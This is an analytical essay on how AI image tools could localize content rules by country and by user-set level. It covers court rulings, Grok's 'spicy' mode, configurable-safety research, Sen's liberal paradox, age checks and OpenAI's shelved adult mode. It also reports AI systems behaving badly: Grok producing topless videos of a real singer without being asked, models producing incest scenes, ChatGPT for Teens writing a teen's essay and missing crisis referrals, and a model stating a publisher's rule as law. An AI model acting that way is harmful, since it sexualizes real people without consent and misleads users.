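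Google won on the main point in the CJEU's *Case C-507/17* (2019). The judges reasoned that many countries do not recognize this right, and that the balance between privacy and access to information is "likely to vary significantly around the world". EU law therefore required Google to remove links only for searches from within the EU, and to use measures that at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching them. The court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, had warned that less democratic governments might copy a worldwide removal duty in order to censor the web, according to Chambers' *ECJ confirms territorial limitations of the right to be forgotten*.

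Nine days later the same court seemed to rule the opposite way. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then leader of the Austrian Greens, a "corrupt oaf" and a "rotten traitor". An Austrian court ordered Facebook to stop showing the post, and Facebook hid it only in Austria. The CJEU held in *Case C-18/18 Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019) that the EU directive on online services sets no territorial limit on such orders, so national courts may give them worldwide effect if they take account of international law.

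Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) reports criticism that this contradicted the Google ruling and would let the most censorious member state set the standard for the world. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the court decided what EU law requires in the Google case and what it permits in the second. The Google judgment also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

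The later Austrian rulings were less sweeping than critics had feared. The Austrian Supreme Court's *Worldwide Obligation of Facebook to Cease and Desist* explains that an appeal court had refused to limit the order to Austria, and that Facebook did not raise the point again. Kettemann, Kreml and colleagues (2020), in *No "Censor for the World"*, consider the case a poor precedent for that reason and because it was only a preliminary injunction. In another case in March 2020, the same court limited a similar order to Austria, according to Iacino's *Cease and desist order against hosting provider* (2020).

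Both disputes were about real people, whose reputations can suffer wherever someone reads about them. That is the strongest argument for a worldwide order, and it applies equally to an AI picture that undresses a real person. The argument is much weaker for the beach picture. If Indonesia wants to keep its public from seeing bare breasts, a rule for users in Indonesia achieves most of what the country could reasonably ask.

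### Leaving instead of adapting

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, blocked all users in the United Kingdom on 24 July 2025 after deciding that adapting to British law would cost too much. Its explanation, reposted in *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom* (Shakes Fist, 2025), called the geoblock "our last possible option". The Online Safety Act would have required two risk assessments, age checks, wider moderation and continuing paperwork. Civitai counted more than 250 pages of law and 3,000 pages of guidance, and expected compliance to take hundreds of hours and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. Mistakes could lead to heavy fines and, for managers, criminal liability.

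Civitai was defending an unpopular decision and made the law sound as alarming as it could. It cited a £1.05 million fine on OnlyFans as proof that Ofcom was already using the Act, but Ofcom had imposed that fine under an older law. Civitai also faced more regulatory risk than most art sites because of what users had done with its models of real people. Still, a small company can't absorb legal costs as easily as Google can, so localization favours large providers.

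When Civitai blocked Britain, users there lost access to its landscapes and cartoon dragons as well as its pornography. Ofcom approached 25 services it considered high risk in an enforcement programme opened in September 2026, and several responded by blocking Britain too, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Companies can later restore access. Pornhub's owner restricted access from Britain in February 2026 and readmitted people with iPhones and iPads in May, after Apple began checking ages on the devices themselves, as 404 Media's *UK iPhone and iPad Users Can Watch Porn Again* reports.

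### Whether a country's law expresses what its people want

Localization spares people the bans of other countries. In the made-up example of six markets, each user would lose three types of picture instead of fifteen. Its defenders also argue from self-government. They say that a people may decide what is decent in its own country and write that decision into law, and that a company in California has no standing to overrule it with a content policy they never voted for.

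A country's law may not reflect what its people decided. Thai law punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison. The Move Forward party promised to amend that law and won the most seats in the 2023 election. Thailand's Constitutional Court ruled that the party's campaign to change the law was an attempt to overthrow the monarchy, and dissolved the party in August 2024. Voters had other reasons to choose Move Forward, so the result doesn't prove that most Thais wanted the change, but the court closed off the usual way of finding out. A provider that refuses to generate a cartoon of the king can therefore say that it is obeying Thai law, but can't honestly claim to be respecting the wishes of Thais.

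Pakistan's law against insulting the Prophet seems to have wide support, but public agreement is poor evidence of what people think when critics risk being killed. Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab, criticized the law, and his own bodyguard shot him dead in 2011. Christians and Ahmadis can also be accused under the law, though they had little influence over it.

Russia poses a different problem, because the law may well match majority opinion. Since December 2022, Russia has banned "propaganda" for same-sex relationships aimed at people of any age. In a 2019 Pew survey, 74% of Russians said that society should not accept homosexuality and 14% said that it should. Suppose a woman in Kazan wants a birthday card with a drawing of herself and her girlfriend at a kitchen table. Both women are clothed, and the 74% will never see the card. It is not obvious that even a democratic vote would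 give the majority authority over it.

Democracies have such laws too. Spain punishes insults to its crown, although in 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that it had violated freedom of expression by convicting two men who burned a photograph of the king. Denmark, one of the first countries to legalize pornography, has banned the improper treatment of holy books in public since 2023. A provider therefore can't sort these laws just by whether a country holds free elections.

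### What a provider can do about a bad law

A provider could follow only those laws that meet human rights standards, which require, among other things, that a ban be necessary for a legitimate purpose. It would have some guidance on the Russian law, because the European Court of Human Rights ruled against an earlier version in 2017. But it would often have to judge for itself whether a law meets the standards, and disobeying a law can endanger its staff. In 2021, Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app after officials threatened to prosecute their local employees.

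A company can also obey a local law but tell users when it does, as OpenAI promises to do when the law makes ChatGPT leave something out. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law. The woman in Kazan still wouldn't get her card, but she would at least know that the state had forbidden it and that the company had not found her relationship indecent.

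Disclosure can also help people organize. In August 2020 Facebook blocked a group of about a million members that discussed the Thai monarchy. Visitors in Thailand saw a notice that the government had requested the block, and Facebook said it would challenge the order in court. The group's founder, an academic living in Japan, opened a replacement, and hundreds of thousands of people joined within about a day. Meta also publishes reports on what it restricts in each country. In one entry for Britain, Meta counted more than 10,000 items restricted after notices about advertising for regulated goods, so many local restrictions are not repressive. AI providers could publish similar counts of the requests they refuse under each country's laws.

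Disclosure does not make every kind of obedience to local rules acceptable, because giving people false or slanted information is different from leaving out a picture. OpenAI has been working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the same day as Albergotti's report, OpenAI promised that localization may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". That promise covers products OpenAI offers directly to consumers and may not cover a version built for a government. The company's red lines against persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation apply to every version.

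A provider can also leave, as Civitai left Britain. That avoids complicity, but the woman in Kazan loses the translator and the homework helper as well as the card. Leaving makes most sense when a government demands something worse than refusing requests, such as handing over the names of people who asked for forbidden pictures. A provider that localizes should keep as few records of those requests as the law allows, because the records could endanger the people who made them. Some users will turn to open models on their own machines instead.

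### Following law and following custom

A provider could go beyond following local laws and also follow local custom, for example by refusing to depict bare breasts wherever most people would dislike them, even if they are legal. Unlike a law, custom has no text that users can read and no date on which it changes. It also has no court to interpret it, as most laws do, so the company would have to decide for itself what the custom is.

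A tool that followed local opinion would be guessing a person's values from her location. Even in Saudi Arabia, the most one-sided country in the Michigan survey, a tool that veiled every woman's face would contradict the answer of about one person in four. A Saudi woman who can't get a picture because of a law can object to the law, but a tool that refuses because people like her are supposed to be modest insults her by stereotyping her. It also adds weight to the local majority she may already be arguing with.

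A user's name or language is an even worse basis than location for guessing which rules they would want, because it would apply stereotypes about a country to people who have left it. For example, a Turkish name on a Berlin account does not justify drawing people in longer sleeves.

Local knowledge is still useful for filling in details the user leaves open, such as the style of a wedding in Karnataka, and for recognizing local insults like those in CuRSE-Bench. But local custom should influence only what the tool draws first, and should not lead it to refuse an adult's plain request.

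### The five requests in three countries

France, Indonesia and Pakistan differ on nudity and depiction about as much as any three large countries do. The table shows what a provider would probably do for an adult user if it followed only local law.

| Request | France | Indonesia | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclining nude in oils | Draw it | Probably draw it, under the exception for art | Doubtful; obscenity law has no general exception for art |
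| Topless woman on a beach | Draw it | Refuse, with a notice | Refuse, with a notice |
| Breast self-examination diagram | Draw it | Draw it | Draw it |
| Edit that uncovers a veiled woman's hair | Sharing it can be a crime without her consent, unless it is clearly AI-made | Possibly a crime if someone passes it off as real | Possibly a crime if someone publishes it and harms her reputation |
| Portrait of the Prophet Muhammad | Draw it | Risky under the blasphemy law | Refuse, with a notice |

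Localization works best for the beach picture. The user in Nice gets it, the user in Jakarta learns which law prevents it, and neither has to live under the other's rules. The portrait is more troubling because a historian in Lahore can't get a copy of the Tabriz painting for a lecture, while a student in Lyon can get one in a few seconds. The provider has a good reason to refuse the historian, since the law allows the death penalty and she may not be the only person at risk, but it should not present the refusal as respect for her beliefs.

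The rule for edits that remove a woman's veil should not depend on the user's country. If a man in Lyon uploads a photograph of a woman in Lahore, the tool will apply the rules for France, and it has no information about where she lives. She has no control over which country's rules apply, so only a rule that covers every user can protect her.

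## Letting users choose their own level

A rule written for all of Indonesia applies equally to a life-drawing teacher in Jakarta and a cleric in Aceh. Where the law allows, a provider can instead let each adult choose. Most schemes offer content levels ranging from mild to explicit.

### From a menu to the model

The simplest scheme has users choose from a few levels, ordered from most to least restrictive. AI Dungeon is a text adventure game that a language model writes as people play. Its help page *What are the AI Safety Settings?* lists three levels: Safe, Moderate and Mature. According to AI Dungeon, they correspond roughly to the American film ratings PG, PG-13 and R.

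A grid has a separate scale for each subject. YouTube has video sellers rate their videos in several categories, such as strong language, with three levels in each. An image tool with a grid would let someone accept nudity and refuse gore, which isn't possible on a single scale that puts both at the same level.

The provider also decides who may choose the higher levels. Usually this means adults, and proving age is a separate problem. Some providers also charge for access. When xAI launched Grok's spicy mode in August 2025, only SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers could use it, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grok Imagine launches 'Spicy Mode' for AI‑generated adult videos* (2025). On Xbox consoles, parental controls cap the rating of content that a profile can play or view.

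The user, the law, the deploying business and the provider may each set a maximum level, and the tool has to apply the lowest. Suppose levels run from 0 (everyone clothed) to 4 (explicit sex). If a user picks 4 in a museum's teaching app that stops at 2, in a country whose law permits 3, she gets 2. Unless the tool tells her which limit applied, she may think the setting is broken.

A provider can apply that number in the same ways as a country's rule, by changing the model's instructions, adjusting the threshold on the image check, or using a separately trained version of the model. If the provider changes the instructions but forgets the threshold, the image check will block the nudes the model draws.

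Levels also differ in whether they set a limit on explicit content or a target for it. In AI Dungeon the level is a limit, so a player on Mature can still have a story about a lost dog. Grok's spicy mode worked more like a target. *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, a statement by RAINN, an American organization against sexual violence, quotes a test by Jess Weatherbed of The Verge. Weatherbed got topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift on her first use of the tool without asking for nudity, which a user who wants only a limit has no reason to expect.

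### Grok, Civitai and the game ratings

Grok's video tool launched with four modes (Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy), according to The Village Voice's *Grok has a new “spicy” NSFW mode*. A later guide, Aiarty's *How to Enable and Troubleshoot Spicy Mode in Grok Imagine*, tells users to switch on "Display NSFW content" (not safe for work) in the phone app and prove they are over 18. It says the website blocks the mode completely. Aiarty is a software vendor, and its steps may be out of date because xAI changes the product often.

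The upper limit is clearer. It is Musk's R-rated standard, or local law where that is stricter. The R rating is an odd ceiling for an adult mode, since American cinemas admit children to R-rated films with a parent. The rating also has no test for consent, because the people who rate films watch finished work whose actors agreed to appear in it. The standard is therefore some help with the invented woman on the beach, but it doesn't help with a photograph of a real woman.

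Many of Grok's users want explicit material. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covers a report that put such uses at "well over half" of traffic. *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) includes complaints about Grok that customers sent to the US Federal Trade Commission, one of which contains the demand in the title. But people who want explicit pictures had good reason to pick Grok over its rivals, so this evidence is a poor guide to what users of other tools would choose.

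Civitai, the model-sharing site that lost its card payments, has more levels: PG, PG-13, R, X and XXX. Partial nudity starts at R, graphic nudity at X and overtly sexual pictures at XXX. Users choose which levels to see. Both software and users help moderate the site because, according to Civitai, AI detects patterns while people recognize context. The bans that payment companies demanded apply at every level, and the higher levels are now on the separate site that takes only cryptocurrency.

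The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), run by ratings authorities from several parts of the world, gives games and apps a separate rating for each territory. A developer fills in one questionnaire about the product's content, IARC applies each territory's standards to the answers, and the app store shows each user the local rating. For example, a new game in which players bet pretend money at roulette might be rated for teenagers in the United States and for adults only in most of Europe and in Australia. The ratings authorities monitor the results and correct mistakes. More than 19 million games and apps have these ratings, according to IARC's *The International Age Rating Coalition*.

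IARC's ratings are specific to each region, but an Xbox combines them with a personal setting. The local ratings board decides what each rating means, and the user's profile determines the highest one allowed. An image tool could similarly separate facts from judgement by describing each picture once (bare breasts, no sexual activity, no identifiable person, hair uncovered) and comparing the description with the user's own limits.

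This would be harder for pictures than for games. A developer describes a finished game, whereas an image tool would need software to describe every new picture, and nudity detectors make many mistakes. A shared questionnaire also lets regions differ only on what its questions cover. Without a question about whether women's hair is covered, for example, no region can base a rating on that.

### Rules written in plain language

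A provider can let people write the rule themselves instead of choosing from a menu. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what to allow. The config is included in the instructions the model receives before each conversation. One config, for a game studio, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Editing the text changes the rule without retraining the model.

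The researchers sorted training requests into eight kinds of risk, such as violence and privacy violation. Allowing or forbidding each kind gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and wording each combination in ten ways produced 2,560 written configs. They paired requests with configs and collected several answers to each pair. An answer got a small penalty for containing a permitted risk, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a large one for containing a forbidden risk. The model then learned to prefer answers with lower penalties. When asked for an erotic story, for example, it learned to prefer writing one if the config allows sexual content and refusing if it doesn't.

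For the main test, the researchers scored answers to 3,200 requests. They had left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training configs, so the results for unfamiliar configs are the most relevant to nudity.

| Model | Familiar configs: helpful and within the rule | Familiar configs: helpful but broke the rule | Unfamiliar configs: helpful and within the rule | Unfamiliar configs: helpful but broke the rule |
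|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, config only | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, config and training | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, config only | 32.8% | 0.8% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o, config and partial training | 55.7% | 13.3% | 50.8% | 16.5% |

Training made the small Llama model almost three times as likely to give a helpful, permitted answer under an unfamiliar config. Most of the gain came from refusing less, since about one in six of its helpful answers broke the rule both before training (2.9 of 17.6) and after it (8.0 of 50.8). That is still an achievement, because when the researchers simply trained a version to stop refusing, three quarters of its helpful answers broke the rule.

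GPT-4o judged these answers, and versions of the same model had written the training examples, which may have inflated the method's scores. In a smaller test with human judges and five realistic configs, the trained Llama model gave helpful answers within the rule to 77% of 200 requests and broke the rule on 8%. It had particular trouble when only part of a request was allowed.

One of those five configs was for a book publisher in "the Arab and Islamic regions" and barred alcoholic drinks. Asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the trained model wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. The story followed the publisher's rule but also presented it as law, stating that alcohol is prohibited in those regions, although shops sell it legally in Lebanon, Tunisia and Morocco.

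Zhang and colleagues wanted authorized people, such as a company's safety experts, to submit configs for the provider's approval instead of letting users write their own, because someone who can write any config can permit anything. A provider could let individuals choose from a list of configs it had already approved, which would be a set of content levels with longer descriptions.

Later systems have applied the idea to filters. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text according to a policy supplied with each request. OpenAI tested it on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger version got fewer than half of the items right. The image filters that PolicyShiftGuard tested also take their policy at run time.

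Also in 2025, Yu Lei and colleagues adapted image generators to individual users by giving them a profile of each user, with details such as age, religion and mental health. The generator then leaves out what such a person would probably not want to see. Users don't have to write anything, but the method has the same problem as following local custom, because a Muslim woman would get images based on a prediction about Muslim women in general unless she could correct it.

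### The argument from autonomy

The argument for user-set levels has four premises: adults may decide for themselves what to read and look at in private; a picture of an invented adult, made for one willing person, wrongs nobody else; this person knows better than a company or a government what she wants to see; and the provider can offer the choice at a reasonable cost. If all four are true, the provider should let her choose.

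States that openly enforce morality reject the first claim. Even people who accept it may doubt that it obliges companies to do anything, since a bookshop can decline to stock erotica without violating anyone's freedom to read. The reply is that there are many bookshops, while a few providers supply the models behind many apps. If they all refuse, an adult may in practice have nowhere to go except the less careful sites that already benefit from cautious rules. OpenAI, at least, has accepted a version of the principle. It wrote in its 2025 announcement of the Model Spec that it wanted users and developers to "fully customize model behavior" within boundaries it sets.

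Feinberg's account of offence supports the claim that private pictures of invented adults wrong nobody, but it doesn't extend to pictures of real people.

Users know their own tastes best, but they are less reliable judges when self-control is involved. Someone who decides at noon that he wants no pornography may change the setting at midnight and regret it in the morning. The tool can respect both decisions by applying a stricter setting at once and a looser one only after a delay. British gambling sites already handle deposit limits this way, with a 24-hour wait for increases.

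The argument is weakest on how much judgment it requires of providers. A provider that offers an explicit level must constantly decide whether a figure looks 17 or 19, a decision that rarely arises for one that refuses everything sexual. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't "draw a hard line" will face "more gray areas". According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia's lawsuit alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" or "girl" mean a minor. That advice may be sensible for a request about a girls' night out, but it is dangerous in a mode that sexualizes whatever the user describes.

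### What a level cannot settle

A content level reflects the user's own taste, so it can keep that user from being offended but can't protect other people from harm. When Weatherbed's videos showed Taylor Swift topless, Weatherbed controlled the setting that allowed it. Charging for the setting doesn't protect the person shown either. Virginia argues that when Grok restricted image generation to paying users, this "simply made that generation profitable".

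The attorneys general of 35 American states and territories, including the District of Columbia, asked X for a different kind of setting, one that would let all users control whether Grok can edit their content. The D.C. Attorney General's office describes their letter in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* images. The setting would give the choice to the person who posted a photograph, who is often the person in it. It would not stop someone from saving the photograph and uploading it to another tool, and a user who never opens the settings would depend on X's default.

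User-set levels also don't remove the need for a default rule. AI Dungeon starts everyone on Safe, and many players will probably stay there because people tend to keep default settings. A provider could make new users choose a level first, but it would still decide what the options are, and some people who only want to make a birthday card would rather not answer a question about nudity.

A mild starting level is meant to prevent surprises. If an adult in Nice types "a topless woman on a beach", that level is a good reason for the tool to ask her to confirm the request, but a poor reason to refuse it.

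The provider also chooses the categories, which tend to reflect its own society. YouTube's scheme counts "hell" and "damn" as strong language, though these words are more likely to offend American churchgoers than people in Berlin. Tenor, Google's library of short animations, matches its filter settings to American film ratings and doesn't allow R-rated nudity even when a developer turns the filter off.

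These schemes have detailed rules about skin and almost none about hair. A Muslim woman who chooses the mildest level may still get an image of a bare-headed woman in a short-sleeved dress, because the people who defined that level didn't consider it immodest. A stricter level won't fix this. She needs a setting for head coverings, and perhaps others for alcohol or sacred figures, each separate from nudity. Users won't want to fill in a form with fifty such questions, but a model that understands plain language could take a one-sentence instruction such as "Cover women's hair, and don't draw the Prophet."

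### The prude, the lewd and the book

Even a perfect set of levels can't satisfy people who care about what others see. The economist Amartya Sen proved a more general version of this in 1970, with D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* as his example.

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with the complaint that majority voting is illiberal, since a majority could decide the colour of your walls. A liberal would leave some matters to the person concerned. Sen asked whether a society can do this and also follow the Pareto principle, the rule that society should rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) notes that economists normally assume any reasonable measure of welfare satisfies this principle.

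There is one copy of the book and three possible outcomes: the prude reads it (a), the lewd person reads it (b), or nobody does (c). The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd person to it, so he ranks the outcomes c, a, b. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it and would least like it to go unread, so he ranks them a, b, c. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a retelling in which the lewd person's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption".

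Society then has to rank the outcomes:

- Outcomes b and c differ only in whether the lewd person reads the book. That is his own business, and he prefers b, so b ranks above c.
- Outcomes c and a differ only in whether the prude reads it. That is the prude's business, and he prefers c, so c ranks above a.
- Both men prefer a to b, so by unanimity a ranks above b.

The ranking is circular, with a above b, b above c, and c above a, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. If the lewd person reads the book, for instance, both men would have preferred that the prude read it.

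The circle depends on both men having meddlesome preferences, meaning preferences about what the other one reads. It disappears if either man cares most about his own reading. Suppose the lewd person did, and ranked the outcomes b, a, c. The two men would no longer agree that a is better than b, and society could rank the outcomes b, c, a. The same is true if the prude cares most about his own reading and ranks them c, b, a.

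Sen took the result as a reason to doubt the unanimity rule, since the two people in this case agree only because each wants to control the other. He suggested that liberty may depend less on the rules of collective choice than on people coming to respect one another's personal choices. In 1976 he added that someone can hold a meddlesome preference without wanting it to count. The prude may dislike the thought of his neighbour reading Lawrence and still think it would be wrong to act on that dislike.

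Others kept unanimity and changed the idea of a right. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that people can waive their rights. The two men could then agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd person won't, an outcome both prefer to b. Sen doubted that such an agreement would protect liberty, because somebody would have to check that the prude was reading. In the same year Robert Nozick argued that rights don't belong in a social ranking. They settle certain matters in advance, and society ranks only what is left. On Nozick's view the lewd person reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would have preferred the reverse.

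User-set levels follow Nozick in letting each person control his own screen but not what the neighbours see. A provider that adopts them takes a side between the prude and the lewd, although supporters sometimes present levels as neutral because both get what they choose for themselves. The prude's strongest wish is that nobody read the book, and the provider has decided that such wishes shouldn't count. There are good reasons for that decision, especially with pictures of invented people. But a woman who objects to strangers undressing her in a photograph isn't meddling in the way the prude is, because the picture is of her.

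### The five requests at two levels

The table assumes an adult user in a country whose law allows the picture.

| Request | At a mild level | At a frank level | Should the user's level decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclining nude in oils | Offer a draped figure, or ask her to confirm | Draw it | Yes |
| Topless woman on a beach | Offer a swimsuit, or ask her to confirm | Draw it | Yes |
| Breast self-examination diagram | Draw it | Draw it | No, since it is medical at any level |
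| Edit that uncovers a veiled woman's hair | Refuse without her consent | Refuse without her consent | No, since the choice belongs to the woman shown |
| Portrait of the Prophet Muhammad | Depends on a separate setting | Depends on a separate setting | Only for what the user herself sees |

Letting users choose a level works well for the first two requests. The life-drawing teacher can get a nude, and people who find nudity distasteful can avoid it wherever they live. The breast diagram should be available at every level, because women who prefer modest pictures can also get breast cancer.

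A separate setting for portraits of the Prophet could ensure that the tool never draws him for a devout user, even if she asks for a scene from early Islamic history. This is worth offering, and few tools do. But it would not stop a student in Lyon from generating such a portrait, which the devout user may mind just as much.

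## Checking age before showing adult content

A provider that offers explicit content levels to adults needs a way to keep children out. Asking for a date of birth isn't enough, because a 14-year-old can type any year. Age assurance covers every method of establishing age. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* divides these methods into verification using documents, estimation from physical features, and inference from information a company already has.

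### Documents, faces and habits

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie. Software reads the date of birth and compares the selfie with the document photo. This is the most reliable method for people close to their 18th birthday, because the date is right if the document is real and belongs to the user. It fails when someone borrows or forges a document, and it excludes people without one. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity.

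Document checks are the most intrusive method. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked one of its suppliers may have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photographs. The supplier had used the photographs to review appeals about age.

Estimating age from a face needs only a selfie, and the provider doesn't have to learn who the user is. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests that NIST, the US standards institute, runs on about eleven million official photographs. For people aged 18 to 24, most algorithms are off by two to five years on average. A service that admitted everyone who looked 18 would admit many 17-year-olds, so services set a higher threshold, often 25, and send anyone who looks younger to another check.

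In the results to August 2025, the share of 17-year-olds who passed at a threshold of 25 ranged from 2% to 52% depending on the algorithm, so the choice of supplier matters a great deal. By May 2026, the lowest error rate at this threshold was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

Errors also vary by sex and place of birth. One of the best algorithms, from the company Regula, wrongly passed about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. NIST doesn't test disguises or tricks. In July 2025 people got past Discord's facial check by pointing the camera at a video game character.

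Australia paid for a trial of working age-estimation systems, tested mostly on school students. The best were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). The systems were much less useful for people close to the age limit. With the limit set at 13, seven systems together admitted 63% of 12-year-olds and turned away 24% of 13-year-olds. For a limit of 18, services wrongly admitted almost no minors only if they required an estimated age of at least 21 or 22. The trial's example of a sensible rule is to admit people who look 21 or over, refuse those who look under 15, and ask everyone in between for more evidence.

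The company that ran the trial certifies age checks commercially, so it had some interest in a favourable result, but it did report that the checks wrongly admitted more minors among people with darker skin. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian examined the data and challenged the trial's statement on bias.

Most suppliers in the trial deleted the selfie after use, and two could process it on the user's own device. But according to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*, some age-check providers were building tools that would let police, regulators or coroners retrace a person's checks. These tools need records that a privacy-minded provider would not keep.

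Predicting age from behaviour requires nothing extra from the user. ChatGPT's system uses how long an account has existed, when it is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI's policy is to treat the user as a teenager.

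OpenAI predicts age by analysing every user's habits, which reduces the privacy even of adults who never ask for anything explicit. To stop this, an adult with access to verification has to prove her age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an ID, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

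Large companies at least have a reputation to protect. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) warns that smaller AI firms may be tempted to sell the data they collect. It notes that the companion app Character.AI reserves the right to share users' data with advertising partners.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults starting in December. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He hadn't warned his staff, and the company had introduced its advisory council on wellbeing only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation.

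OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council, and all eight members objected. They argued that minors would find a way to access the erotica, and that it could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it would go ahead.

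In early March OpenAI delayed the launch again, this time without a new date. By then it had limited the plan to text, so adult mode would not have helped anyone who wanted a painted nude even if it had launched. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson described the text as smut rather than pornography.

Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the reasons. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that erotica served the company's mission, and some investors thought it offered little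 profit for the risk. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 ChatGPT still restricted erotica and the project had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Twelve million minors, and the adults on the other side

According to the Journal, OpenAI's age prediction at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would be classed as adults.

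The 12 million are minors the system would have treated as adults, and many of them would not have looked for erotica. Adult mode might also have required a stronger check, since The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the app's code mentioned verification for users over 18. The Financial Times gave an error rate of about 10%, which may include adults classed as minors. But even if only one in ten of the 12 million had used the mode, that would have been 1.2 million minors.

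OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that none would ever be foolproof. With a threshold set at an estimated age of 25, the best facial algorithms wrongly pass only about 2% of 17-year-olds, but they also send most young adults to another check. The table shows this trade-off for Regula's algorithm, applying NIST's measurements to 1,000 hypothetical people of each age.

| Threshold | 17-year-olds wrongly admitted | 18-year-olds sent to another check | 20-year-olds sent to another check |
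|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 25 or over | 24 | 960 | 880 |
| Looks 28 or over | 5 | 992 | 969 |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 keeps out 19 more of the 17-year-olds and stops 89 more of the 20-year-olds. A 20-year-old who is stopped can show a passport, which takes a few minutes, but one who has no document, or doesn't trust the company with one, is locked out. Most people in their forties would pass at either threshold.

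The same trade-off applies to predicting age from behaviour. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly 1.1 billion are adults. If a stricter setting wrongly classed 5% of those adults as minors, a made-up but plausible rate, 55 million people would have to prove their age or use the version for teenagers.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched that version as ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, it applies automatically to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system classifies as a minor. It is a collection of settings and filters, not a separate model. One setting reduces sensitive content, and teenagers can't switch it off. OpenAI's rules for minors also bar first-person sexual roleplay, even if it isn't explicit.

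Criticism began the next day. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a test in which a Business Insider reporter posed as a 15-year-old and, with only a little persistence, got the chatbot to write his school essay. On 8 October, an American campaign group published a much larger test, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

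Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. The group rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, largely because of how it handled mental health crises. ChatGPT didn't refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists thought it should. Its limits on sexual content worked better. It refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, though it answered in character as a partner when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?"

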